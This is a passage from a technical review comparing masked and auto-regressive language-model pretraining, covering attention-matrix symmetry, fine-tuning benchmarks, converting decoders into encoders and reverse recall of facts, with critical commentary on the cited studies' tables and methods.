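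The argument is weaker for real masked prediction. Both changes occur only if both positions are targets, because the derivation includes only attention from positions where the network makes a prediction. At BERT's masking rate, only about 15% of the positions a target attends to are targets themselves, and most of those show [MASK] instead of a word. Saponati and colleagues put the ratio of symmetric to other changes at about 25% for the usual masking rates. The derivation also leaves out the softmax and ignores that a state supplies keys and values for predictions at other positions.

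The second claim is that auto-regressive training makes a few columns of W much larger than the rest. Column k multiplies entry k of the state that receives attention, so a large column gives that entry a strong effect on the scores, whichever position is attending. The argument is that an early token serves as context for many predictions, while few tokens help to predict it. Each time it serves as context, it contributes a change to W of the form (some vector) × xⱼᵀ, where xⱼ is the early token's state. The columns where xⱼ has large entries can therefore keep growing.

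The formal proof of this part is invalid as written because it concludes that columns grow more than rows overall. The squared entries of a matrix have the same total whether they are added by column or by row, so columns can exceed rows only in how uneven their sizes are. One step of the proof also gives rows the larger variance, which would favour large rows. The evidence for column dominance therefore has to come from measurements.

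### Measurements on released models

Saponati and colleagues measured both properties in dozens of released models. The symmetry score compares the symmetric part S of the matrix with the remainder A, which changes sign when one exchanges rows and columns:

symmetry = (‖S‖² − ‖A‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖A‖²)

where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and close to 0 for a large random one. (The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which does not fit the stated range of −1 to 1.) The directionality score compares unusually large rows with unusually large columns. It is −1 if only columns stand out and 1 if only rows do. The table gives the median over each model's layers.

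| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | masked | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT, 12 layers | masked | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| BERT, 24 layers | masked | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| RoBERTa, 24 layers | masked | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT, smaller version | masked | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT | auto-regressive | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | auto-regressive | 0.15 | −0.58 |
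| Mistral 7B | auto-regressive | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | auto-regressive | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Symmetry separates the two groups well, except for ModernBERT, a masked model from 2024 that scores about the same as GPT-2. One possible reason is that ModernBERT, like Llama and Mistral, rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The attention score between two distant words is then no longer computed from the plain product of W_q and W_k.

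Directionality separates the groups less clearly. The smallest BERT has the most extreme value in the table, and the largest Llama is close to some masked models. The measurements may contain errors, since the published results list Llama 3 8B twice, with directionality scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

For a more reliable comparison, Saponati and colleagues trained their own networks with BERT's 12-layer design, some on masked prediction and others on next-token prediction, for 200,000 steps on each of three datasets. The masked networks became more symmetric on all three, most of all in their later layers. The auto-regressive networks developed larger columns, although the difference was smaller on some datasets. In their middle layers, W came closer to the opposite of symmetry, where "bank" gives "rates" a high score and "rates" gives "bank" an equally low one.

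### Starting with a symmetric matrix

If masked training moves W towards symmetry, starting from a symmetric matrix might save time. Saponati and colleagues tested this by giving W_k the same random starting values as W_q. The last column of the table shows how much earlier the network that started symmetric reached the other network's final loss, as a share of the training run.

| Network and training text | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Training saved |
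|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw (online comments) | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama (web pages) | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The gain was much smaller with 12 layers than with 4, and it disappeared on Jigsaw, the smallest dataset. It may well shrink further in larger networks, which Saponati and colleagues did not test. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but remained more symmetric than those initialized in the ordinary way.

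The gain may come from an initial tendency to attend to the same position and to similar states, rather than from symmetry itself. If W_k starts equal to W_q, a position's score for itself is the dot product of its query with itself, which is never negative, so the network starts with this tendency. Testing a symmetric starting matrix without it would separate the two explanations.

The losses are also hard to interpret. A loss of 0.256 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.3, far below the 3.23 of the largest BERT that Devlin and colleagues tested. The average loss probably includes positions that are much easier to predict than masked words, such as padding at the end of short texts.

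### What paired networks divide between them

While the studies so far looked for differences between objectives, He and Toyoizumi found something that cloze, auto-regressive and masked prediction have in common. They trained two identical networks, or towers, side by side and joined their states before the softmax, so the pair made each prediction together. They trained one pair for each objective, plus a pair for a smaller BERT and a second run of the larger BERT. All the pairs were trained on the same 3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

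After training, they froze both towers and gave each its own new output layer, so that each had to predict words alone. For every token a, they then calculated a preference score:

s(a) = log p₁(a) − log p₂(a)

p₁(a) and p₂(a) are the average probabilities that the two towers give to token a. If the first tower gives "because" an average probability of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. As printed, the formula averages over all positions in the text, but the score measures which tower predicts a token better only if the average covers just the positions where that token is the right answer.

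At the start, the towers differ only in their random parameters. He and Toyoizumi call the tower with the higher average probability over all words the primary tower and count it as the first. Training led the towers to specialize in a similar way under all three objectives. The table shows average scores for some groups of related words.

| Words in the group include | Cloze (ELMo) | Auto-regressive (GPT) | Masked (BERT-large) |
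|---|---|---|---|
| is, was, were, be, been | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
| but, only, than, however, because | 0.98 | 1.11 | 2.16 |
| film, book, law, history, theory | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| john, christian, william, david, charles | −0.99 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| world, states, american, british, french | −1.05 | −1.37 | −0.69 |

The primary tower was better at predicting verbs, auxiliaries, adverbs and prepositions, and the secondary tower was better at proper names. Other nouns and adjectives were split between the two. This follows partly from defining the primary tower as the one with the higher average. Grammatical words make up a large share of any text, so the tower that predicts them better will usually be primary. The definition does not explain why the towers differ in this way, and word frequency explains little of it, since its rank correlation with the preference score was only 0.16 to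 0.22.

To compare the objectives, He and Toyoizumi correlated the scores of the 5,000 most frequent tokens.

| Pairs of towers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, first and second run | 0.94 |
| ELMo and GPT | 0.91 |
| BERT-large (first run) and BERT-base | 0.72 |
| BERT-large (first run) and ELMo | 0.57 |
| BERT-large (first run) and GPT | 0.57 |
| BERT-base and ELMo | 0.27 |
| BERT-base and GPT | 0.26 |

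ELMo's and GPT's scores correlate almost as closely as those from two runs of the same model, although the models differ in network type and visible context. This supports He and Toyoizumi's conclusion that the division is a property of language and not of the model, but the figures for BERT show that the training setup matters too. A correlation of 0.57 means that one model's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's, and for BERT-base the share is only 7%.

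ELMo and BERT both use words from both sides, yet ELMo's scores are much closer to GPT's than to BERT's, so the visible context does not explain which models have similar scores. ELMo and GPT both predict every token from intact text, while BERT predicts 15% of the tokens from corrupted text.

Training time may also matter, because He and Toyoizumi stopped each run after about one day on six chips, before the models had converged. BERT makes far fewer predictions per pass, so it may have been at an earlier stage of learning when training stopped. The networks also differed in size, with 384 numbers per state in BERT-base, 512 in BERT-large, 768 in GPT and 4,096 in ELMo. The two BERTs had the same objective and training text, but their correlations with GPT were 0.26 and 0.57, so network size or training progress must account for a good part of the differences.

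## Which objective gives better representations for understanding tasks

Researchers usually compare pretraining objectives by fine-tuning the resulting networks on labelled tasks. Devlin and colleagues argued in 2018 that masked prediction would come out ahead, on the strength of four claims:

1. To understand a word in a text, a network needs the words on both sides of it.
2. Combining the two sides in every layer works better than joining them at the end.
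3. Masked prediction makes it possible to train such a network, because the input no longer contains the target.
4. The benefit is larger than the cost of predicting only 15% of the tokens.

The two middle claims are well supported. A softmax over left and right states that are joined late cannot represent some simple dependencies between the two sides, and Baevski and colleagues found that predicting from both directions jointly worked modestly better than predicting from each separately. Masking does stop the leak, although XLNet and Electric stop it in other ways.

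Late merging is still useful when the main model can't be retrained. *Acquiring Bidirectionality via Large and Small Language Models* (2024) joins the final states of a large left-to-right model to those of a separate backward model, much as ELMo does, to get better vectors for single words. The same backward model works with any large model that shares its vocabulary, and the method needs access only to the large model's final states.

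How much a network needs both sides, and how much it loses by making fewer predictions, are questions for experiments.

### BERT's own comparison

The smaller BERT and GPT are nearly the same size, and BERT averaged 79.6 on GLUE against GPT's 75.1. But BERT was trained on about four times as much text, in batches four times as large. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained a left-to-right version of the smaller BERT on BERT's own data. None of the networks in this table was trained to judge whether one passage follows another.

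| Pretraining | Entailment (MultiNLI) | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Film reviews (SST-2) | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 83.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right | 82.1 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, with a two-way LSTM added for fine-tuning | 82.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The ten-point gap on SQuAD arises because a fine-tuned left-to-right network has to score each word of the passage as a possible start of the answer without using the words after it. If the question is "Who founded the bank?" and the passage begins "Ann Lee founded the bank", the network has to score "Ann" before it has processed "founded".

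The added LSTM supplies this missing context. It started from random parameters and learned only from the labelled questions, yet it recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the context available to the network when it answered, and at most 3 points came from what it had learned in pretraining. On MultiNLI, where the network can classify the sentence pair from a state with access to all the words, the gap was only 1.8 points. The gap is also large on the paraphrase task, but that task has only about 3,600 labelled pairs, so its scores are probably noisy.

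Devlin and colleagues kept the left-to-right network's causal mask during fine-tuning because removing it made the results worse. Removing the mask seems to work better in larger models. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which were pretrained only with causal attention, scored higher on GLUE when fine-tuned with bidirectional attention.

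### Thirty-eight models under one protocol

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. A full run covered 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order for every model. They then did more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs on 12 datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds for each.

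Every model, including those with causal pretraining, had bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, so all of them could use the whole text when they answered, unlike the left-to-right BERT. The table shows averages for three datasets per group. The masked models had a masking rate of 40%.

| Task group | 210M, masked | 210M, auto-regressive | 610M, masked | 610M, auto-regressive | 1B, masked | 1B, auto-regressive |
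|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Question answering | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Finding relevant documents | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

Masked prediction is clearly better than auto-regressive prediction on question answering. Part of the margin comes from ReCoRD, a set of fill-in questions about news passages, on which the 610-million-parameter auto-regressive model scored 0.4 and the masked model scored 39.9. The masked model also scored much higher on SQuAD (77.8 against 69.4) and SQuAD 2.0 (70.6 against 56.4). A model gets about 50 on SQuAD 2.0 by calling every question unanswerable, so the auto-regressive model had learned little on that task.

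In classification, the gap between the two objectives is larger on tasks that compare two texts. At 610 million parameters, the auto-regressive model scored 0.3 points below the masked model on film reviews, 2.8 below on identifying duplicate questions and 7.1 below on MultiNLI. Under a causal mask, the hidden states of the first text contain no information from the second, so the network has to learn to include it during fine-tuning.

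The auto-regressive models had little time to adapt to bidirectional attention, because fine-tuning stopped after 1,000 steps of 32 examples, about 8% of MultiNLI's training set. The auto-regressive model with 1 billion parameters scored only 71.9 on MultiNLI, below the 74.6 of the one with 210 million, which suggests that it adapted badly. Longer fine-tuning might narrow the gap between the objectives.

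Auto-regressive pretraining does as well as masked pretraining at recognizing names in text. It leads by half a point at 610 million parameters, but that lead depends on the masking rate, since a masked model trained with 20% masking scored 92.8. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognizing names requires less of the wider context than the other tasks do, but they did not test this.

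### No single best masking rate

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the best masking rate depends on the task as well as on the size of the network.

| Masking rate | Question answering, 210M | Question answering, 1B | Finding documents, 210M | Finding documents, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.7 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| 30% | 51.0 | 62.0 | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| 40% | 49.4 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
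| 50% | 48.7 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.0 |

Document search improves as the masking rate rises at both model sizes. In question answering, the small model does best at 20% masking and the large one at 40%, which fits Wettig and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit from more masking.

The 1-billion and 610-million-parameter models both show a drop at 30% masking, and no known trade-off would make 30% worse than both 20% and 40%. Each result comes from a single pretraining run, so the drop may be chance. If so, differences of a few points in question answering are weak evidence throughout the study.

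### What the weaker training signal costs

An auto-regressive model predicts every token, while a masked model with a 40% masking rate predicts only 40% of them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned the 610-million-parameter models at several points in pretraining to see how much this difference matters.

| Tokens of pretraining | Classification, masked | Classification, auto-regressive | Finding documents, masked | Finding documents, auto-regressive |
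|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 68.2 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 47.8 |
| 12 billion | 72.5 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 65.2 |
| 24 billion | 81.4 | 80.6 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| 47 billion | 85.6 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 94 billion | 86.4 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 76.1 |

Auto-regressive training is well ahead at first and then levels off. Much of its early lead comes from making more predictions per token. The masked network needs 12 billion tokens to make about as many predictions as the auto-regressive one makes in 5 billion. At those points, the masked and auto-regressive networks score 72.5 and 73.6 on classification, 89.4 and 89.5 on names, and 27.9 and 26.9 on question answering. They are far apart only in document search, where the masked network leads by 54.5 to 47.8.

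Later in training, each masked prediction improves the network more than each auto-regressive one. After 47 billion tokens, the masked network has made fewer predictions than the auto-regressive network has after 24 billion, but it scores 5 points higher on classification. For this task, then, the claim that the benefit of masked prediction outweighs its drawback holds only with enough training text. Devlin and colleagues found masked prediction ahead on MultiNLI almost from the start, but their left-to-right network kept its causal mask during fine-tuning.

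Fine-tuning results also varied less with the learning rate after auto-regressive pretraining, so a user needs fewer trial runs to find a good value.

### Auto-regressive training first, masked training second

If a model learns faster with one objective but ends up performing better with the other, training with each in turn might work better than using either alone. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this by splitting 42,000 training steps between the two objectives in different proportions, again with 610 million parameters and a masking rate of 40%.

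| Auto-regressive steps, then masked steps | Classification | Names | Question answering | Finding documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 42,000 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 + 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000 + 21,000 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000 + 10,000 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000 + 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Spending about a quarter of training on the auto-regressive objective gave the best result in every group of tasks. This mix also beat the best purely masked model of the same size at any of the four masking rates, by only 0.3 points on classification, names and document search, but by 2.8 on question answering. Given the variation between pretraining runs, the safest conclusion is that a quarter of the training budget can go to the auto-regressive objective without loss, and probably with a small gain.

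The masking rate also affected scores less when 2,000 masked training steps followed 40,000 auto-regressive ones than it did in purely masked models.

### Encoders and decoders in matched pairs

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained far longer. Their Ettin models are pairs of one encoder and one decoder, in sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same design and training text, and differ only in the objective and the attention mask. They were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, though the 1-billion pair stopped at a third of that. Both encoders and decoders are strong for their size. For example, the 1-billion decoder averaged 59.0 on ten tests, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

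Weller and colleagues then converted each model by training it on the opposite objective with the opposite mask, for another 50 billion tokens (a third as many for the largest pair). The document search scores measure ranking on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. The last two columns show averages over the ten tests, most of which require a model to choose or write a continuation.

| Model | MultiNLI, 400M | MultiNLI, 1B | Finding documents, 400M | Finding documents, 1B | Continuations, 400M | Continuations, 1B |
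|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 91.8 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 89.9 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
| Encoder made from the decoder | 87.6 | 89.0 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| Decoder made from the encoder | 89.4 | 90.5 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 49.1 | 52.2 |

The 400-million-parameter encoder beats the converted 1-billion-parameter decoder on MultiNLI, 91.3 to 89.0. Conversion did not improve MultiNLI scores, and at these two sizes it lowered them slightly. It helped much more with document search, where it closed about two thirds of the gap with the encoder at 400 million parameters and over 90% at 1 billion. The remaining difference in document search is only 0.1 at the largest size, although Weller and colleagues call converted decoders "subpar" in general.

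The gap between the original encoder and decoder on MultiNLI is 3.1 points at 400 million parameters and 1.9 at 1 billion, much smaller than the gaps of 7 and 12 points in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned for one to four passes over the whole dataset, so their smaller gaps support the suspicion that 1,000 steps were too few for the auto-regressive models in the other study. Weller and colleagues' models had also trained on up to 20 times as much text.

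Turning encoders into decoders works poorly at larger sizes. The converted model matches the original decoder at 68 million parameters but is nearly 7 points behind at 1 billion. Weller and colleagues tested the encoders by putting three masks after the text and having the model fill them in one at a time. The 400-million-parameter encoder got 6.4% on trivia questions, against 18.3% for the decoder.

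They also write that encoders beat decoders on SciQ, a set of science questions, but this comes from a mistake in a table. In the decoder rows, the scores for SciQ and a test of social situations are swapped. Once corrected, the 400-million-parameter decoder scores 91.8 on SciQ and the encoder 65.6.

### Which pronoun the models expect

Weller and colleagues also used the pairs to study gender bias. They took sentences about people in various occupations from WinoGender, half with pronouns that fit a stereotype for men and half with pronouns that fit one for women, and recorded whether each model preferred a male, female or neutral pronoun. The encoders filled in a masked pronoun. For the decoders, they compared the perplexity of the sentence when it contained each pronoun.

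These methods should measure the same thing. If two sentences differ only in the pronoun, the ratio of their probabilities equals the odds of one pronoun against the other given the rest of the sentence. A perfect encoder and a perfect decoder would therefore give the same odds.

The trained encoders used neutral pronouns much more often than the trained decoders, while both used male pronouns more often than female ones. The use of female pronouns increased with model size, steadily in decoders and irregularly in encoders. Since the training text was the same, the objective or the mask must be behind the difference between encoders and decoders, but the experiment doesn't show how. A preference for "they" also doesn't show that a model is unbiased, since it can result simply from the word being common in such sentences.

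In a harder version of the test, the model must identify who the pronoun refers to, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 400-million-parameter encoder got 70.3% right and the decoder 55.3%. After conversion with 50 billion tokens of masked training, the decoder still got only 55.1%. As on MultiNLI, this training did not bring the decoder up to the encoder's level.

### Whether the two studies conflict

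Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that starting from a decoder is the best way to get a good encoder, but Weller and colleagues conclude that a converted decoder still performs worse than a model trained as an encoder from the start. The number of tokens used for conversion cannot explain the disagreement, because the longest conversion in the first study used 52 billion tokens and the usual one in the second used 50 billion.

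The longest conversion to masked training made up 34% of all training in the first study and 2.4% in the second. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried shorter conversions and compared each with a masked model that had the same number of extra masked steps.

| Extra masked steps | Share of all training | Classification, from decoder | Classification, from encoder | Question answering, from decoder | Question answering, from encoder |
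|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 85.4 | 87.1 | 47.9 | 63.6 |
| 12,000 | 22% | 87.8 | 87.6 | 63.2 | 66.6 |
| 22,000 | 34% | 88.4 | 87.5 | 66.6 | 67.7 |

With a share of 5%, the converted decoder was behind on classification and far behind on question answering, as Weller and colleagues found. After the longest conversion, it led on classification but was still a point behind on question answering. The two studies mostly agree where they test similar things.

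Other differences in method may have added to the contrast. Weller and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens during conversion and the other group masked 40%, so the other group trained on nearly three times as many predictions for the same amount of text. Weller and colleagues also used a different objective, masked next-token prediction, which predicts a masked word from the state one position earlier. In "the [MASK] raised its rates", the state at "the" predicts "bank" and can now draw on "raised" and "rates". This keeps the one-position shift that a decoder has already learned, so the network has less to relearn, but it may also leave each state describing the next word more than its own.

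The learning rate is a less likely cause. Training normally ends by lowering it almost to zero, which may make the network harder to change. Weller and colleagues started from such networks and raised the rate again, whereas Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, in their from-scratch experiments, changed the objective while the rate was still high. But the conversions in the table also started from networks whose learning rate had already fallen, and they succeeded.

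Another explanation, from Weller and colleagues, is that 100 billion tokens is too little text. Models learn faster at first with auto-regressive training, so it would look better in a short experiment than in a long one. The levelling-off in the first study supports this. But the second study had both more pretraining and a smaller share of conversion, so it cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require training a decoder on 2 trillion tokens and then converting it with several hundred billion more.

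### Converting released decoders

In practice, the choice is often between training an encoder from scratch and adapting a decoder that someone else has already trained. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) adapted two decoder families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Some of the researchers had also worked on the 38-model study.

They tested the steps of the conversion separately on the smallest model of each family. Removing the causal mask only for fine-tuning improved word labelling and document search but lowered scores on XNLI, a multilingual version of MultiNLI, and on predicting human ratings of summaries. This resembles the pattern in the 38 models, where auto-regressive pretraining did well on names and badly on entailment. After 10 billion tokens of masked next-token prediction, every score was higher than with the original causal model. XNLI scores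 rose by 0.8 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Qwen, and scores for predicting summary ratings rose by 9.0 and 8.4.

Many adapted decoders skip the masked phase and start with contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. Contrastive training matters most when people use the vectors without fine-tuning. On MTEB, a large collection of such tests, it beat masked training alone by more than 13 points. But models trained only contrastively did worse after fine-tuning on XNLI and the summary ratings. Masked training followed by contrastive training matched or beat either method alone on all the tasks.

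Longer conversion made the models forget parts of their original training. When Boizard and colleagues increased the conversion data from 10 to 30 billion tokens of English text, Gemma lost 7 points on document search in Arabic, and Qwen lost about 2 points on code search and on judging mathematical reasoning. Weller and colleagues converted their decoders on text from the original training mixture, so their models probably forgot less.

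Boizard and colleagues recovered much of the loss by averaging the parameters of the converted model and the original decoder equally. This worked even though the original had learned to run with a causal mask and the converted model without one. For Qwen, the two sets of parameters had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so conversion had changed the network only slightly. Using multilingual text, mathematics or code for 20% of the training text helped further.

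Averaging weights can also transfer skills from other models. Boizard and colleagues averaged their converted Qwen with a version that Alibaba had trained to detect unsafe text, then fine-tuned the result for 500 steps. It beat the alternatives by more than a point on average across three safety datasets. An encoder trained from scratch has no such related models to merge with. This advantage of decoders has little to do with their training objective.

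### A temporary switch to left-to-right prediction

Auto-regressive training can also help a network that is already an encoder. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted ModernBERT and its French counterpart to medical text. They trained one version on masked prediction throughout. The other switched to a causal mask and next-token prediction, then returned to masked prediction for a tenth as many tokens. Both versions used the same text and amount of computation.

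On eight French tasks, the detour through auto-regressive training raised the average from 58.9 to 61.6 for the smaller model and from 63.0 to 64.2 for the larger. On 11 English tasks, it added 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English gain is smaller because the English model had probably already seen medical text, while the French one had not. This explanation fits the finding that auto-regressive training is most useful early, when a network still has much to learn from the text.

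They then froze some of the layers of the smaller French model, to find out where the benefit arises.

| Training | Average on French tasks |
|---|---|
| Masked prediction only | 58.9 |
| Detour | 61.6 |
| Detour, lowest 8 layers frozen during the left-to-right phase | 59.3 |
| Detour, next 7 layers frozen during the left-to-right phase | 61.2 |
| Detour, lowest 8 layers frozen during the return to masking | 61.2 |

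The benefit nearly vanished when the lowest layers were frozen during the left-to-right phase. Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that next-token prediction improves these layers because it gives a training signal at every position. However, they did not freeze the same layers in the masked-only model. Adapting to medical vocabulary may require changing the lowest layers under any objective, in which case freezing them would hurt both models. Copying the detour model's lowest layers into the masked-only model did not transfer the benefit, so the improvement depends on how the layers work together.

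In a further test, a simple classifier had to detect a made-up medical fact hidden in a long document from the frozen encoder's summary vector. The classifier was right 62.2% of the time with the detour model's vector and 51.6% with the masked-only model's. Guessing gives about 50%, so the masked-only vector contained almost no usable information about the fact, and the detour vector contained only a little.

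### Logical deduction

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, Elamparithy et al., 2025) argues more broadly for bidirectional attention. "Causal" in the title refers to reasoning about causes, not to the causal mask, and the experiments test logical deduction. A problem might state that Batman is kind and generous, that kind and generous people are helpful, and that helpful people are friendly, and ask whether Batman is friendly. An encoder can relate all the facts and rules to one another in every layer, while a decoder processes them in order and may reach a rule before the facts that the rule needs.

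Several models were fine-tuned on 40,000 problems with up to seven steps and tested on problems with up to 11. In a second test, random strings of characters replaced the adjectives.

| Model | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version (encoder) | 71% | 61% |
| BART, smaller version (encoder and decoder) | 74% | 55% |
| Flan-T5, smaller version (encoder and decoder) | 76% | 54% |
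| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters (decoder) | 73% | 53% |

The decoder did slightly better than BERT with ordinary words and worse with random strings, though BERT's 61% on random strings is not far above guessing on a yes-or-no question. The models also differ in size, design and training text, so the objective may not explain these results.

GPT-5, a decoder from 2025, solved every problem in both tests without any fine-tuning, but it needed about 90 hours for work that BERT finished in ten minutes. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Like repeating the input, this lets a causal model process the early facts again after it has read the later ones. The results support using a small fine-tuned encoder where speed matters, but they don't show a limit on what decoders can deduce.

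### Where the leading embedding models come from

The main present-day use of pretrained representations is to compute the vectors that search engines and similar systems store, one for each document. BERT-style encoders long dominated this field, but by 2025 adapted decoders, many with 7 billion parameters or more, held the top of the MTEB ranking. In April 2026, Boizard and colleagues named Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma as the systems to beat. Both come from companies that adapted their own language models.

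This ranking does not show that auto-regressive pretraining gives better representations. Because companies want to generate text, they have trained many large decoders but far fewer large encoders. Weller and colleagues guess that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would beat the leading 7-billion-parameter models, but the largest encoder they trained has only 1 billion. Below about 1 billion parameters, where they trained both kinds, the encoder was better at entailment and, at nearly every size, at document search.

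Small encoders are also still heavily used. In March 2025, more than six years after its release, the smaller BERT had 90 million downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

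## Recalling facts in reverse and learning from examples in the prompt

The evidence only partly supports the common view that masked prediction lets a model recall a fact in the opposite order from the training text. There is hardly any support for tying learning from examples in the prompt to the auto-regressive objective, though researchers long associated this ability with GPT.

### Why left-to-right training leaves out the reverse

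Suppose a training text reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". If the name, the words in the middle and the title each count as one token, the auto-regressive loss is

− log p(name) − log p(is the director of | name) − log p(title | name, is the director of)

The last term trains the network to predict the title from the name. The name is a target only in the first term, where the network has nothing to predict it from. To answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", the network must predict the name from the title, and no term trains it to do that. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failure.

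A model can reach the lowest possible loss on a fact in one direction without learning the reverse. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common directors with one film each. If the text gives the name first, a perfect left-to-right model has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.91, on the name and 0 on the title. If the title comes first, the loss is 6.91 on the title and 0 on the name. The total is the same in both orders, as the chain rule requires, but a network can reach it on name-first text without learning to predict the name from the title.

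The network's forward predictions imply the answer, because one could run the network on all 1,000 names and pick the name that makes the title most probable. A single pass from the title doesn't perform that search.

### Facts in one order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Facts in a third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

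| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama also failed, and training on a much larger set of facts did not help.

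Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent from one of these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. Fine-tuning to protect privacy might also have made GPT-4 reluctant to answer, but Llama models without such fine-tuning had a similar gap.

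The failure to recall facts in reverse concerns facts stored in the model's parameters. If the prompt contains the fact in one order, the model can answer a question that asks for it in the other order, because the hidden states at the question's tokens can attend to both the name and the description.

### Fixed and varying masking rates

Masked prediction sometimes hides the name and shows the title, which trains the model to make the missing prediction, from title to name. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) argues that reverse recall fails because training uses a single prediction order. A model has the "factorization curse" if the probability it gives a text changes when it predicts the tokens in a different order from the one used in training.

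The experiment compared objectives on invented pairs of a key and a value, each two tokens long. The models trained on all the pairs and some of the questions about them, in both directions, and were tested on the remaining questions. The varying masking rate is the one used in masked diffusion, drawn anew between 0 and 1 for each text.

| Objective | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
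| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, on normal and reversed text | 100% | 0% |
| Masked, fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masked, varying rate | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the text token by token does not help because it also reverses the names. The model learns to write "Barrington Daphne" after the title, but the answer must start with "Daphne". Reversing the order of the keys and values while keeping each one intact solved the task.

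With a fixed masking rate, the model did equally badly in both directions, so its problem was recall in general rather than reversal. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that a fixed rate rarely hides all of a long name, so the model usually predicts one part of the name from another. They also suggest that a model trained with 85% of each text visible may perform poorly when that proportion changes.

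The first explanation is easy to quantify. If a name has four tokens, masking at a fixed rate of 15% hides all four in 0.05% of cases, while masking at a varying rate hides them all in 20%. Many of those cases also hide at least part of the title. If the title also has four tokens, the chance of hiding the entire name and showing the entire title is 0.026% at the fixed rate and 0.16% at the varying rate. The varying rate makes these useful training examples about six times as common, but they are still rare.

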